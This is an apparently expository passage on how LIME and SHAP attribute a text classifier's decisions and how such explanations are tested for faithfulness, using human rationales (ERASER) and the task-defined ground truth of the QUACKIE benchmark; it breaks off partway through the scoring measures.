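# Ground-truth tests for explanations of text classifiers, and the choice of perturbation unit in LIME and SHAP

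## How LIME and SHAP explain a text classifier, and what it means for them to be right

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of text to one of several classes. For example, it may sort film reviews into positive and negative ones. Most classifiers learn the task from labelled examples, and most produce a score for each class, usually a probability, as well as a predicted class. We write $f(x)$ for the score that the classifier gives to one chosen class, say "negative", for the text $x$.

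Large neural classifiers compute their scores using millions of parameters, and inspecting those parameters rarely shows why a particular review was classified as negative. A post-hoc explanation is an account of a classifier's decision, produced after training and without changing the classifier. It is usually an attribution, a list of scores for how much each part of the text contributed to $f(x)$. Finding such a list is called the attribution problem. Saha, Majumdar and Mitra (2022), in *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods*, call an explanation method model-agnostic if it treats the classifier as a black box and makes no assumptions about its architecture or parameters. Such a method can work only by altering the text, running the classifier again, and measuring how the score changes.

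LIME and SHAP are the best-known methods that work this way, and they remain a common starting point in applied work, for instance in *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (2026). They leave open how to tell whether the resulting scores are right, and whether to remove single words, fragments of words or whole sentences. For the first question, Rychener, Renard and colleagues (2020) proposed a benchmark in *QUACKIE*, built on a classification task whose definition determines what the evidence is. In a companion paper, *On the Granularity of Explanations in Model Agnostic NLP Interpretability* (2020), the same group called the choice of what to remove a crucial and often overlooked setting (NLP is natural language processing). The two questions are hard to separate, as a two-word text will show after the algorithms are described.

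### LIME

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). It is based on the idea that a linear formula may describe a classifier reasonably well near one particular text, even if the classifier is too complicated to summarise as a whole.

The procedure starts by splitting the text into $d$ perturbation units, the pieces that the explainer will remove or keep as wholes. For text these are normally words. LIME then draws random masks. A mask $z$ is a list of $d$ zeros and ones, where 1 keeps a unit and 0 removes it, and each mask produces one altered text $x_z$. The set of all altered texts that can arise in this way is the neighbourhood of $x$. LIME runs the classifier on each sampled text and records $f(x_z)$. It gives each altered text a weight $\pi_x(z)$ that is larger the closer the text is to the original.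 Finally it fits a surrogate, a simple model $g$ that predicts the classifier's score from the mask alone:

$$g(z) = w_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{d} w_j z_j .$$

The coefficient $w_j$ is the attribution for unit $j$. A positive value means that the unit's presence goes with a higher score for the class.

Ribeiro and colleagues write the whole thing as one minimisation:

$$\xi(x) = \arg\min_{g \in G}\; \mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g), \qquad \mathcal{L}(f,g,\pi_x) = \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(x_z) - g(z)\bigr)^2 .$$

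Here $G$ is the class of permitted surrogates, $\mathcal{L}$ measures the surrogate's error in reproducing the classifier's scores, giving more weight to nearby texts, and $\Omega$ penalises complexity. For text, LIME sets $\Omega$ to infinity when more than $K$ coefficients are nonzero, so the reader sees at most $K$ words. Because solving this exactly is intractable, LIME first picks $K$ words using the Lasso (a form of regression that drives weak coefficients to zero), then fits their weights by least squares.

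The details matter more than this summary suggests. Mardaoui and Garreau (2020), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, worked through the default software as it stood in October 2020. It first draws the number of words to remove, uniformly between 1 and $d$, and then draws which ones. An average altered text has therefore lost about half of its vocabulary. The unit is a distinct word, so if "good" occurs ten times, all ten occurrences go together. The default number of altered texts is 5,000. The weight depends only on the share of distinct words removed, $s/d$:

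$$\pi = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\bigl(1-\sqrt{1-s/d}\,\bigr)^2}{2\nu^2}\right), \qquad \nu = 0.25 \text{ by default.}$$

A text that has lost a tenth of its words gets a weight of about 0.98, one that has lost half gets 0.50, and one that has lost all of them gets 0.0003. By default, the last step is ridge regression, which adds a small penalty on the size of the coefficients. The penalty hardly matters with 5,000 samples and a few dozen distinct words.

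Leaving aside the step that selects $K$ words, Mardaoui and Garreau proved that LIME's coefficients settle around fixed values as the number of samples grows, and they gave an explicit formula for those values. When the kernel width $\nu$ is large, a word's coefficient is approximately proportional to the difference between the average score over altered texts that keep the word and the typical average for the other words. The results are reassuring for simple classifiers. For example, they applied LIME to a rule that outputs 1 if "food" is present, or if "about" and "everything" are both present. On a review with 35 distinct words, LIME gave large coefficients to those three words and values near zero to the rest.

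Mardaoui and Garreau know of no principled way to choose the kernel width $\nu$, and the choice can change the sign of a word's coefficient. In one of their experiments, with the same classifier and text, the coefficient of the word "came" was negative at a width of about 0.1 and positive above 0.2.

### The Shapley value and KernelSHAP

SHAP, for SHapley Additive exPlanations, replaces LIME's hand-picked weights with ones derived from a principle. The principle comes from cooperative game theory, where the Shapley value is a way to divide a payoff among players who produced it jointly. Let the players be the units of the text, $N = \{1,\dots,d\}$, and let $v(S)$ be the classifier's score when only the units in $S$ remain. The Shapley value of unit $i$ is

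$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

The bracket is the change in score when unit $i$ joins a group $S$ that is already there. The fraction is the probability that exactly the group $S$ precedes $i$ if the units arrive in random order. So $\phi_i$ is the average effect of adding unit $i$, over all orders in which one could build the text up from nothing. In any single order the steps lead from the empty text to the full one, which gives the accounting identity

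$$\sum_{i=1}^{d}\phi_i = v(N) - v(\varnothing).$$

SHAP scores sum to the output on the whole text minus the output on the empty text. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, call this property local accuracy and show that Shapley values are the only additive scores that satisfy it along with missingness and consistency. Missingness means that a unit absent from the input gets a score of zero. Consistency means that if a classifier changes so that a unit's contribution grows or stays the same in every context, the unit's score does not fall.

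Computing the sum directly takes a run of the classifier for each of the $2^d$ subsets. Lundberg and Lee's practical contribution was to show that the same values solve a weighted regression of LIME's type, which an explainer can then approximate from a sample of masks. This is KernelSHAP. It drops the penalty $\Omega$ and minimises

$$\sum_{z} \pi(z)\Bigl(v(z) - \phi_0 - \sum_{i}\phi_i z_i\Bigr)^2, \qquad \pi(z) = \frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|z|}\,|z|\,(d-|z|)},$$

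where $v(z)$ is the score of the text that mask $z$ leaves and $|z|$ is the number of units kept. The weight is infinite for the empty text and for the full text. In practice that means the fitted formula has to match the classifier exactly at those two points. Between them the weights are symmetric: with ten words, a text that keeps a single word counts as much as a text that loses a single word, and seventy times as much as a text that keeps five. LIME's default kernel treats the nearly empty text as almost worthless. As Lundberg and Lee point out, LIME's heuristic weights do not in general produce Shapley values, and its scores can then violate local accuracy or consistency.

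The uniqueness theorem fixes the scores for a given $v(S)$, but it doesn't determine how to define $v(S)$. Lundberg and Lee define it as the model's average output over the values the missing features might have taken, given the features that remain. Text explainers usually just delete the missing words. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes the definition of $v$ as often the most consequential choice in Shapley-based attribution. Replacing missing features with reference values is equivalent to averaging over their likely values given the rest only when the features are independent of each other, which the words of a sentence are not.

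### Two words, two explanations

A classifier might give the review "not good" a score of 0.7 for the class "negative", measured relative to the empty text, but score "not" alone at 0.1 and "good" alone at −0.6. The neighbourhood has only four members, so LIME and SHAP can use all of them instead of a sample.

| Text | Mask | Score relative to the empty text | LIME's default weight | KernelSHAP's weight |
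|---|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 0, 0 | 0 | 0.0003 | infinite |
| not | 1, 0 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| good | 0, 1 | −0.6 | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| not good | 1, 1 | 0.7 | 1 | infinite |

The two words can be added in either order. If "not" comes first it adds 0.1, and if it comes second it adds 0.7 − (−0.6) = 1.3, which averages to 0.7. If "good" comes first it adds −0.6, and if it comes second it adds 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6, which averages to 0. The Shapley values are therefore 0.7 and 0, and they sum to 0.7 as they should. KernelSHAP gives the same values. It finds the two numbers that sum to 0.7 and lie as close as possible to 0.1 and −0.6, and raising each of those by 0.6 gives 0.7 and 0.

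If we fit LIME's surrogate to the same four texts, using each once, with the default closeness weights and no other penalty, the empty text gets almost no weight. The surrogate has three free numbers, so it can fit the other three texts almost exactly. The coefficients are about 1.3 for "not" and 0.6 for "good". Each is the drop in score when only that word is removed from the full review. They sum to 1.9, and the surrogate predicts −1.2 for the empty text, where the true value is 0.

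So "good" has either no influence or a considerable influence towards "negative", depending on the explainer. The classifier is the same in both cases, and the arithmetic is correct in both. A reader who sees the zero without the working might well conclude that the classifier ignores the word, when the word moves the score by 0.6 every time, but in opposite directions. If the explainer treats the phrase "not good" as one unit, the only possible answer is 0.7. The choice of unit therefore affects whether a right answer exists.

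Disagreement of this sort is common outside toy examples. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They conclude that there is no assumption-free attribution method. That seems correct, and it means that no test can check an explainer against a single true score for each word. A test may still be able to check whether the explainer picks out the part of the text that the decision depended on.

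### Methods that use gradients

Explainers with access to the classifier's internals can also use the gradient, which is the rate at which the score changes as the input numbers change. (A neural network converts each token into a vector of numbers, and Rychener and colleagues add up the gradient over that vector to get one score per token.) Saliency maps (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013, *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*) measure importance by the gradient of the class score with respect to the input. SmoothGrad (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017, *SmoothGrad*) averages such maps over many copies of the input with a little random noise added. Integrated gradients (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017, *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*) accumulate the gradient along a straight line from a neutral baseline (for text, a vector of zeros) to the actual input, so that the scores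 sum to the difference between the classifier's outputs for the baseline and the actual input. None of the three is model-agnostic, but tests of LIME and SHAP often include them for comparison.

### Faithful and plausible

To judge whether any of these lists is right, we can use the distinction between faithfulness and plausibility in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), which earlier papers had often confused. Faithfulness, which some authors call fidelity, is how accurately an explanation reflects the reasoning process behind the classifier's decision. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. An explanation can have either quality without the other. The dangerous combination is an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful. The paper's example is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying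 explanation for the program's real reasons.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that asking people which explanations are good does not test faithfulness, because people who already understood the classifier well enough to judge would not need the explanation. They also reject gold labels supplied by people, because such labels record what a classifier ought to use rather than what it does use. Measuring whether explanations improve people's decisions does not test faithfulness either. They imagine an explainer that highlights random content words when the classifier is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions, though the highlights have no connection with how the classifier works.

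Jacovi and Goldberg also argue against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. An explanation is an approximation and loses information, so a determined critic will always find some input on which it fails. It is more useful to ask how faithful a method is, and for which classifiers and texts. A list of attribution scores suits a classifier in which the parts of the text contribute independently. Jacovi and Goldberg state this assumption without endorsing it, and a phrase like "not good" violates it.

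### Two senses of ground truth

"The evidence for the label" can mean either the part of the text that determines the label in the data, such as the part that makes a review negative, or the part that the classifier used. An explanation of the classifier has to match the part the classifier used, but most of the information one can look up is about the part that determines the label.

Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it was right on 94% of held-out posts. LIME's explanation of one prediction picked out "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. A person asked to mark the evidence in such a post would mark something about religion, so a test built on those marks would fail LIME's explanation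 even though it was probably correct. The explanation isn't certain to be correct because the finding about "Posting" came from LIME itself, but separate accuracy tests give it some support. On web pages about the same two subjects, the classifier's accuracy was only 57.3%, while a version trained after the removal of many features like "Posting" reached 69.0%, despite doing worse on the original posts (88.6%). These results are consistent with the original classifier relying on clues peculiar to the newsgroups, though they don't establish which word mattered in which post.

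An ordinary dataset cannot show which clues a classifier relies on, because its labels constrain only the classifier's answers. Suppose that every negative review in a collection contains both the word "refund" and an angry final sentence. A classifier that relies on the word and one that relies on the sentence will give identical answers throughout the collection, and both can be highly accurate. To separate them, somebody has to write a text with one clue and without the other, but this may be a kind of text the classifier has never been given. If the score then drops, the cause may be the missing clue or the strangeness of the altered text. In 2017, Sundararajan and colleagues found that none of the empirical tests they could think of could distinguish faults in the classifier, faults in the attribution method and side effects of altering the data, so they argued from axioms instead. Smilkov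 and colleagues, who also had no ground truth, compared their maps by eye.

Researchers have mostly relied on proxies for faithfulness. Two widely used ones delete part of the text. Comprehensiveness is the fall in the classifier's score when the part marked as important is removed, and sufficiency compares the original score with the score when only that part remains. A third, infidelity, measures how well the attribution predicts changes in the output under small alterations. According to *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026), these three criteria can rank the same pair of explanations differently. Deletion tests also favor explainers that assign scores by deleting words, since the test alters the text in the same way. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) counts an attribution as faithful only relative to a stated family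 of interventions, and only if the model's training covered inputs altered in that way, a standard that ordinary perturbation methods fail. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) uses "pseudo-ground truth", constructed from a single influential word, on the ground that fully faithful explanations are unavailable. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem.

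The way around this problem is to make sure the classifier's evidence is known in advance. Ribeiro and colleagues did this on a small scale in the original LIME paper. They trained sparse logistic regressions and decision trees that used no more than ten features for any one text, read the features off the trained models, and checked how many of them each explainer recovered. LIME found more than 90% on both of their review datasets. This is ground truth in the second sense, and it is good evidence about LIME on simple classifiers, but those classifiers can be understood without LIME. The features used by a large neural network can't be read off in this way, and Rychener and colleagues observed in 2020 that most evaluations of rationales (the passages put forward as evidence for a label) relied on human judgement instead.

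## Rationales marked by people

The commonest substitute for evidence known in advance is to ask people which part of a text justifies its label. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, gathered seven datasets of this kind into one benchmark, and researchers still use its measures. Each text comes with a label and with one or more passages that annotators marked as the evidence for that label. (Tokens in the table are words and punctuation marks.)

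| Dataset | What the classifier has to decide | Tokens per text | What annotators marked | Tokens per marked passage | Agreement (κ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference | Whether a clinical trial found that a treatment raised, lowered or did not change an outcome | 4,761 | Passages of about one sentence | 39 | not measured |
| BoolQ | Yes or no to a question about a Wikipedia article | 3,583 | Passages of about five sentences | 110 | 0.62 |
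| Movie Reviews | Positive or negative | 774 | Phrases | 8 | 0.71 |
| FEVER | Whether a source text supports or refutes a claim | 327 | Sentences | 31 | 0.85 |
| MultiRC | Whether a proposed answer to a question about a text is true | 303 | Sentences | 22 | 0.73 |
| CoS-E | Which of five answers fits a commonsense question | 28 | Words and short phrases | 7 | 0.62 |
| e-SNLI | Whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or neither | 16 | Words | 2 | 0.74 |

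The last column is Cohen's kappa, which is 1 when annotators agree on every token and 0 when they agree only as often as they would by chance.

Only three of the seven datasets have marks on words or phrases. In the other four, annotators marked whole sentences or longer passages, which limits how high a word-level explainer can score. If a FEVER classifier depends on five words in a marked sentence of 31 tokens, an explainer that correctly finds exactly those five recovers only 16% of the marked tokens.

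How much people mark also depends on their instructions. When DeYoung and colleagues hired annotators to mark all the evidence in film reviews, rather than just enough to justify the label, the marked share of the text rose from about 7% to 19%. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP*, tested seven sets of instructions on 100 sentences from film reviews. Workers told to mark words whose removal would lower their confidence in the label marked 21% of a sentence. The share was 45% for workers who saw examples with complete phrases. The ranking of explainers also changed. Integrated gradients agreed better than plain gradients with the first group's marks (0.47 against 0.42) but worse with the second group's (0.34 against 0.41).

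On subjective tasks, annotators may disagree about which tokens to mark. *Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports an agreement of 0.49, on a scale similar to kappa, for the rationales in HateXplain, a dataset of about 20,000 social media posts. The standard practice is to keep the tokens that a majority marked, which hides the disagreement and makes the result look like a single right answer.

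### Scoring agreement

In the sentence "The cast is fine but the film is a complete waste of time", annotators might mark the last five words. If an explainer selects "waste of time", it shares three tokens with the marked phrase, and the two together cover five, so their intersection over union (IOU) is 3/5 = 0.6. ERASER counts a selected passage as a match if this ratio exceeds 0.5, and computes an F1 score from the matches. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the explainer's selections that are correct) and recall (the share of the annotators' selections that the explainer found). Here the IOU F1 is 1. Token F1 applies the same formula to single tokens. Precision is 1 and recall is 0.6, which gives an F1 of 0.75. If the explainer drops "time", token F1 falls to 0.57, but IOU F1 falls to 0 because 2/5 is below the threshold.

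DeYoung and colleagues use the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) to evaluate explainers that give every token a score. To draw the curve, they lower a cutoff from the highest score to the lowest, selecting more tokens at each step, and plot precision against recall. The area is 1 if every marked token scores higher than every unmarked one. An AUPRC is hard to interpret without a baseline, because random scores get 0.014 on Evidence Inference and 0.594 on CoS-E.

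### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Besides agreement scores, DeYoung and colleagues proposed the two deletion measures mentioned earlier. Let $f(x)$ be the probability of the class the classifier predicted for the full text, $r$ the rationale, and $x \setminus r$ the text without it. Then

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = f(x) - f(x \setminus r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = f(x) - f(r).$$

Suppose the classifier gives the sentence above a probability of 0.95 for "negative", 0.60 without "a complete waste of time", and 0.90 for that phrase alone. Comprehensiveness is 0.95 − 0.60 = 0.35, and sufficiency is 0.95 − 0.90 = 0.05. A good rationale has high comprehensiveness and, despite the name, low sufficiency. If an explanation scores each token, we first have to decide how many of the top tokens count as the rationale. ERASER either takes as many as annotators marked on average in that dataset,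 or averages the results over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens.

Both measures can mislead. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (Carton, Rathore and Tan, 2020) applied them to annotators' marks in six datasets. In one Wikipedia comment, the annotator had marked only one of two personal attacks, and removing it lowered the classifier's probability by just 0.001 because the other attack remained. Comments without an attack had empty rationales, which get perfect sufficiency if the classifier predicts "no attack" for an empty text. The paper therefore divides each drop by the drop from the full text to an empty one, and subtracts the sufficiency result from 1 so that higher is better for both measures. If the classifier in the example assigns an empty text a probability of 0.45, the largest expected drop is 0.50. The rationale then has a normalised comprehensiveness of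 0.35/0.50 = 0.70 and a normalised sufficiency of 1 − 0.05/0.50 = 0.90.

Even so, the rationales people marked did not score especially well. On five of the six datasets, their sufficiency was worse for RoBERTa, a large neural language model, than for logistic regression or random forests, although RoBERTa was the most accurate classifier. RoBERTa may use evidence that people do not mark, or it may perform poorly on a text cut down to a few words, but the measure cannot distinguish between these explanations.

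The two kinds of measure can also rank explainers in opposite orders. DeYoung and colleagues compared LIME, gradients and attention (the weights a neural network uses to combine information from its tokens). On film reviews, attention agreed best with the annotators (AUPRC 0.417), while LIME (0.280) was barely above random scores (0.259). But LIME had the highest comprehensiveness, 0.187 against 0.129 for attention, and slightly better sufficiency. The same reversal occurred on BoolQ, MultiRC and CoS-E, but on FEVER and e-SNLI LIME scored best on every measure.

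ERASER's faithfulness results are weaker evidence for LIME than they look, because the measures behind them delete words, as LIME does. In *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021) found that which explainer came out best depended on how the test changed the text. An explainer that deletes words did best when the test deleted words, one that replaces words with likely alternatives did best when the test replaced them, and one that overwrites the rest of the sentence with blank filler tokens did best when the test used filler.

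### What a classifier should use

Jacovi and Goldberg's objection to gold labels applies to every agreement score above. *Comparing Automatic and Human Evaluation of Local Explanations for Text Classification* (Nguyen, 2018) describes a film-review classifier that had learned from its training reviews to associate the names "quentin" and "clint" with positive reviews. A faithful explanation has to list those names, as LIME listed "Posting" in the newsgroup example, and its agreement score falls as a result. An explainer that ignored the classifier and highlighted words like "brilliant" would score well.

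Ju and colleagues offer some evidence that the gap extends beyond unusual cases. They trained a classifier on RACE, a set of multiple-choice questions about short documents, then gave it the documents and answer options with the questions blanked out. It kept its original answer 64.0% of the time, although a person marking the evidence would start from the question. The experiment doesn't prove that the classifier ignored the question when it had one, but in most of the unchanged cases its confidence fell by less than 0.1. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, notes that tests against human rationales assume an accurate classifier must be using the intended evidence. On RACE, the classifier kept its answer without the question more often when that answer was correct (68.4%) than when it was wrong (55.4%), which is hard to reconcile with that assumption.

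*Learning to Explain* (2026) presents ExpNet, an explainer that learns from human rationales how to turn a classifier's attention patterns into token scores. It beat thirteen established methods on token F1 across three benchmarks, which the paper attributes to training directly on human rationales. Such training is a sensible way to produce highlights that people accept, but the higher F1 is no reason to think that ExpNet describes the classifier better than the other methods do.

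Ju and colleagues concede that LIME and gradient methods never see the annotators' marks, so if the methods' scores resemble those marks, the resemblance probably comes from the classifier. High agreement is therefore evidence in favour of such a method, but low agreement could be the fault of either the explainer or the classifier, and the data can't show which.

### Wrong predictions

Rychener and colleagues raise a second problem. Annotators mark the evidence for the correct label, but a classifier that predicts another label need not have used the same evidence. In DeYoung and colleagues' comparison of scoring methods, the classifier answered 48.7% of the CoS-E questions correctly, so for more than half of the questions the marks support an answer it did not give. If these cases stay in the test, a more accurate classifier can raise the explainer's score even if the explainer does not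 change.

Leaving out misclassified texts creates a different problem, because the test set then depends on the classifier. Of 200 reviews, 180 remain for a classifier with 90% accuracy and 150 for one with 75%, and the two sets may share as few as 130. Researchers who use different classifiers are therefore testing their explainers on different reviews. Rychener and colleagues supply fixed classifiers with QUACKIE for this reason. That makes scores comparable, but the test still omits the classifier's errors. Jacovi and Goldberg insist that an explainer should work on incorrect predictions as well as correct ones, and a developer looking for a fault will mostly want explanations of the incorrect ones.

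### Explanations meant for people

Explanations are meant for people, which is a reason to measure their agreement with human rationales for its own sake. *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (2024) takes usefulness to the user as the ultimate goal and treats plausibility as a precondition for understanding an explanation. Schlegel, Mendez-Guzman and Batista-Navarro (2022), in *Towards Human-Centred Explainability Benchmarks For Text Classification*, want text classification benchmarks to include human rationales, at least in the short term. They point out that a nonsensical explanation can warn a user that a prediction is wrong. For some questions, agreement is the right quantity to measure. For example, *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* (2026) compares how closely SHAP and integrated gradients match human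 rationales across demographic groups.

This defends the measurement, but not its use as a test of faithfulness. Schlegel and colleagues accept that overlap with human marks does not show whether an explanation informed the prediction. In the longer term, they would measure whether explanations improve decisions, such as whether to share a misleading claim. The person receiving an explanation often needs it to be true. An applicant refused credit, for example, may spend a year fixing the wrong thing if the reasons given are plausible but false. US lenders must state their principal reasons for refusing credit, and *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* argues that those reasons must reflect the actual basis of the decision.

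Nguyen directly tested how useful explanations are to people. Crowd workers saw film reviews or newsgroup posts with 10 or 20 words highlighted and guessed what a neural classifier had predicted, whether or not the prediction was correct. Nguyen compared their guesses with two deletion measures. The first is the share of words one has to delete, most important first, before the predicted class changes. The second is the average fall in the classifier's probability as the ten most important words are deleted.

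Averaged over many texts, the results from people and from deletion measures roughly agreed. On film reviews, workers guessed the classifier's prediction correctly 52% of the time with random highlights, 80% with LIME using 500 altered texts, and 85% with LIME using 5,000. The share of words that had to be deleted to change the prediction fell from 68% to 20% and then 7%. The relation was much looser for individual explanations. The largest correlation was 0.367, though Nguyen calls the correlations moderate, and for correctly classified posts from one of the two newsgroups, both deletion measures correlated with human success in the wrong direction. In one case the classifier confidently assigned a post from the atheism newsgroup to Christianity, and the highlights included "thank", "mail" and "seminary". Deleting a few words changed the prediction, so the explanation scored well, but the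 workers saw that the post was about atheism and guessed wrong. Deletion measures therefore seem good enough to tell a poor explainer from a decent one, but not to predict whether a particular explanation will help a reader.

Current tools still rely heavily on annotators' marks. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) uses AUPRC, F1 and IOU to score attributions for large language models against the marks of four annotators, whose agreement was low on several datasets. *EvalxNLP* (Dhaini, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) is a toolkit with eight explainers, including LIME and SHAP, and three built-in datasets (Movie Reviews, HateXplain and e-SNLI). It measures plausibility with ERASER's IOU F1, token F1 and AUPRC. For faithfulness, it uses "soft" versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which randomly remove parts of each token's representation in proportion to its score instead of deleting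 whole tokens. It also includes two other faithfulness measures based on dropping or masking the highest-scoring tokens.

In Dhaini and colleagues' demonstration on film reviews, SHAP agreed best with the annotators, with a token F1 of 0.316. The other seven explainers all scored between 0.293 and 0.297, so the measure hardly separated them. SHAP came seventh of eight on soft sufficiency. Plain saliency beat DeepLIFT, a method related to gradients, on both soft measures of faithfulness. It scored 0.251 against 0.095 on soft comprehensiveness, where higher is better, and 0.001 against 0.018 on soft sufficiency, where lower is better. DeepLIFT led on only one of the four faithfulness measures, although Dhaini and colleagues name it as the most faithful explainer, particularly on the soft measures.

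## Ground truth from the definition of the task: QUACKIE

A person who marks the evidence in a film review has to judge which words justify the label. This judgement is unnecessary when the label is a statement about what the text contains. If the task is to decide whether a passage answers a particular question, the evidence for "yes" is the part of the passage that contains the answer. Rychener and colleagues built QUACKIE (QUestion and Answering for Classification tasK Interpretability Evaluation) on this idea.

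### Turning questions into a classification task

The starting point is extractive question answering. A system receives a question $Q$ and a passage $C$, and either copies out the words of the passage that answer the question or reports that there is no answer. If we write $a(Q,C)$ for the system's output and $\varnothing$ for "no answer", we can turn the system into a classifier by holding the question fixed:

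$$h_Q(C) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a(Q,C) \neq \varnothing,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

This needs no new training. The passage is now the only input, so an explainer alters it and leaves the question unchanged. Question-answering datasets record where each answer appears, so we can look up the sentence that contains it and use that sentence as the ground truth. An explainer passes if it gives that sentence the highest score.

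In one example from Rychener and colleagues, a two-sentence passage describes Norman attacks on the Byzantine port of Dyrrachium. The first sentence answers when the Normans attacked ("1185"), and the second answers where the port was ("the Adriatic"). The right explanation therefore depends on the question, and an explainer that always highlights the more striking sentence will be wrong for one of them. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses the same dataset, SQuAD 2.0, in a similar way, testing explanations of three language models on 1,204 pairs of questions, each pair about a single passage.

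People are still involved in producing the labels. For *SQuAD*, Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) had crowdworkers write questions about Wikipedia paragraphs and highlight the shortest segment that answered each one. Rychener and colleagues say that their ground truth needs no human annotation, meaning that nobody has to annotate evidence. A worker who highlights "1185" is answering a question about history, not judging what justifies a classification. This leaves less room for personal judgment than marking the negative parts of a review, but it still leaves some. At least two more workers answered each question in the development and test sets, and for 2.6% of the questions at least one of them found no answer.

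The construction provides a ground truth only for true positives, meaning passages that contain an answer and that the classifier labels "answerable". A passage without an answer has no answer sentence, whatever the classifier outputs. If the passage contains an answer but the classifier outputs "unanswerable", the answer sentence is evidence for a prediction that the classifier did not make. QUACKIE therefore cannot test explanations of "unanswerable" predictions, even when those predictions are correct.

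Rychener and colleagues use the whole sentence containing the answer as the ground truth, rather than the answer alone, because the evidence may lie in the words around the answer. Their example is the question "What is the capital of France?" and a passage containing "The capital of France is Paris". A classifier given only the word "Paris" can't detect that the question has an answer here unless it has already learned some geography, but it could detect from "capital of France is" that an answer follows. With sentences as the ground truth, an explainer that scores words must combine its scores into one per sentence. Rychener and colleagues saw arguments for adding the scores and for taking the highest, and tested both.

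QUACKIE cannot check an explanation at a finer level than the sentence. An explainer could put all its weight on "The" in "The capital of France is Paris" and still pass.

### The data and the two classifiers

QUACKIE uses SQuAD 2.0 and the four test sets of SQuADShifts, which contain SQuAD-style questions about other texts. In *Know What You Don't Know*, Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018) made SQuAD 2.0 by adding to the original dataset over 50,000 unanswerable questions that crowdworkers wrote to look like answerable ones. Every question in SQuADShifts has an answer.

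Both classifiers are publicly available neural language models trained on SQuAD 2.0. "Classif" is a RoBERTa model trained directly on the yes-or-no task. "QA" is a smaller ALBERT model trained to extract answers. It assigns probabilities to the possible start and end points of an answer, from which Rychener and colleagues calculate the probability that the passage contains one.

| Test set | Texts | Sentences per passage | Accuracy, Classif | Accuracy, QA | Cases used, Classif | Cases used, QA |
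|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | Wikipedia | 5.3 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 5,597 | 5,066 |
| New Wiki | Wikipedia | 5.1 | 0.97 | 0.86 | 7,494 | 6,857 |
| NYT | *New York Times* articles | 5.9 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 9,444 | 8,317 |
| Reddit | Reddit posts | 8.8 | 0.88 | 0.56 | 7,882 | 5,121 |
| Amazon | Product reviews | 7.7 | 0.88 | 0.75 | 8,321 | 5,910 |

QUACKIE uses the true positives, except those where the question and passage together exceed 512 tokens. Rychener and colleagues take the high accuracies as a sign that the predictions can be trusted. On the four SQuADShifts sets, however, a classifier that always outputs "answerable" would have an accuracy of 1.00, so high accuracy there is no evidence that a classifier uses the passage.

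The SQuAD 2.0 figures are more informative. Classif is right on 82% of all questions and on 91% of the answerable ones. Asai and Choi (2020), in *Challenges in Information-Seeking QA*, found that giving the same answer every time scores 50.0%, so about half the questions are answerable. Classif must then be right on only about 73% of the unanswerable questions, treating roughly a quarter of them as answerable.

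### Scoring one passage

Rychener and colleagues use three measures, because some explainers only select sentences, some rank them, and some give each one a score. To illustrate the measures, we use an invented passage. The question is "Which river powered Alder Mill?", and sentence 3 contains the answer, "the River Lode". Suppose a word-level explainer gives the following scores.

| Sentence | Words with nonzero scores | Sum | Maximum |
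|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Alder Mill opened in 1802. | Mill 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 2. Barges took its flour down the River Wend. | Barges 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 3. Water from the River Lode drove its two wheels. | Lode 0.3, drove 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 4. A fire damaged the roof in 1851. | none | 0 | 0 |
| 5. The building is now a museum. | museum 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

IoU is the intersection over union from ERASER, but calculated over sentences. Let $s_i$ be 1 if the explainer selects sentence $i$ and 0 if not, and let $t_i$ be 1 only for the answer sentence. Then

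$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\sum_i (s_i \wedge t_i)}{\sum_i (s_i \vee t_i)} .$$

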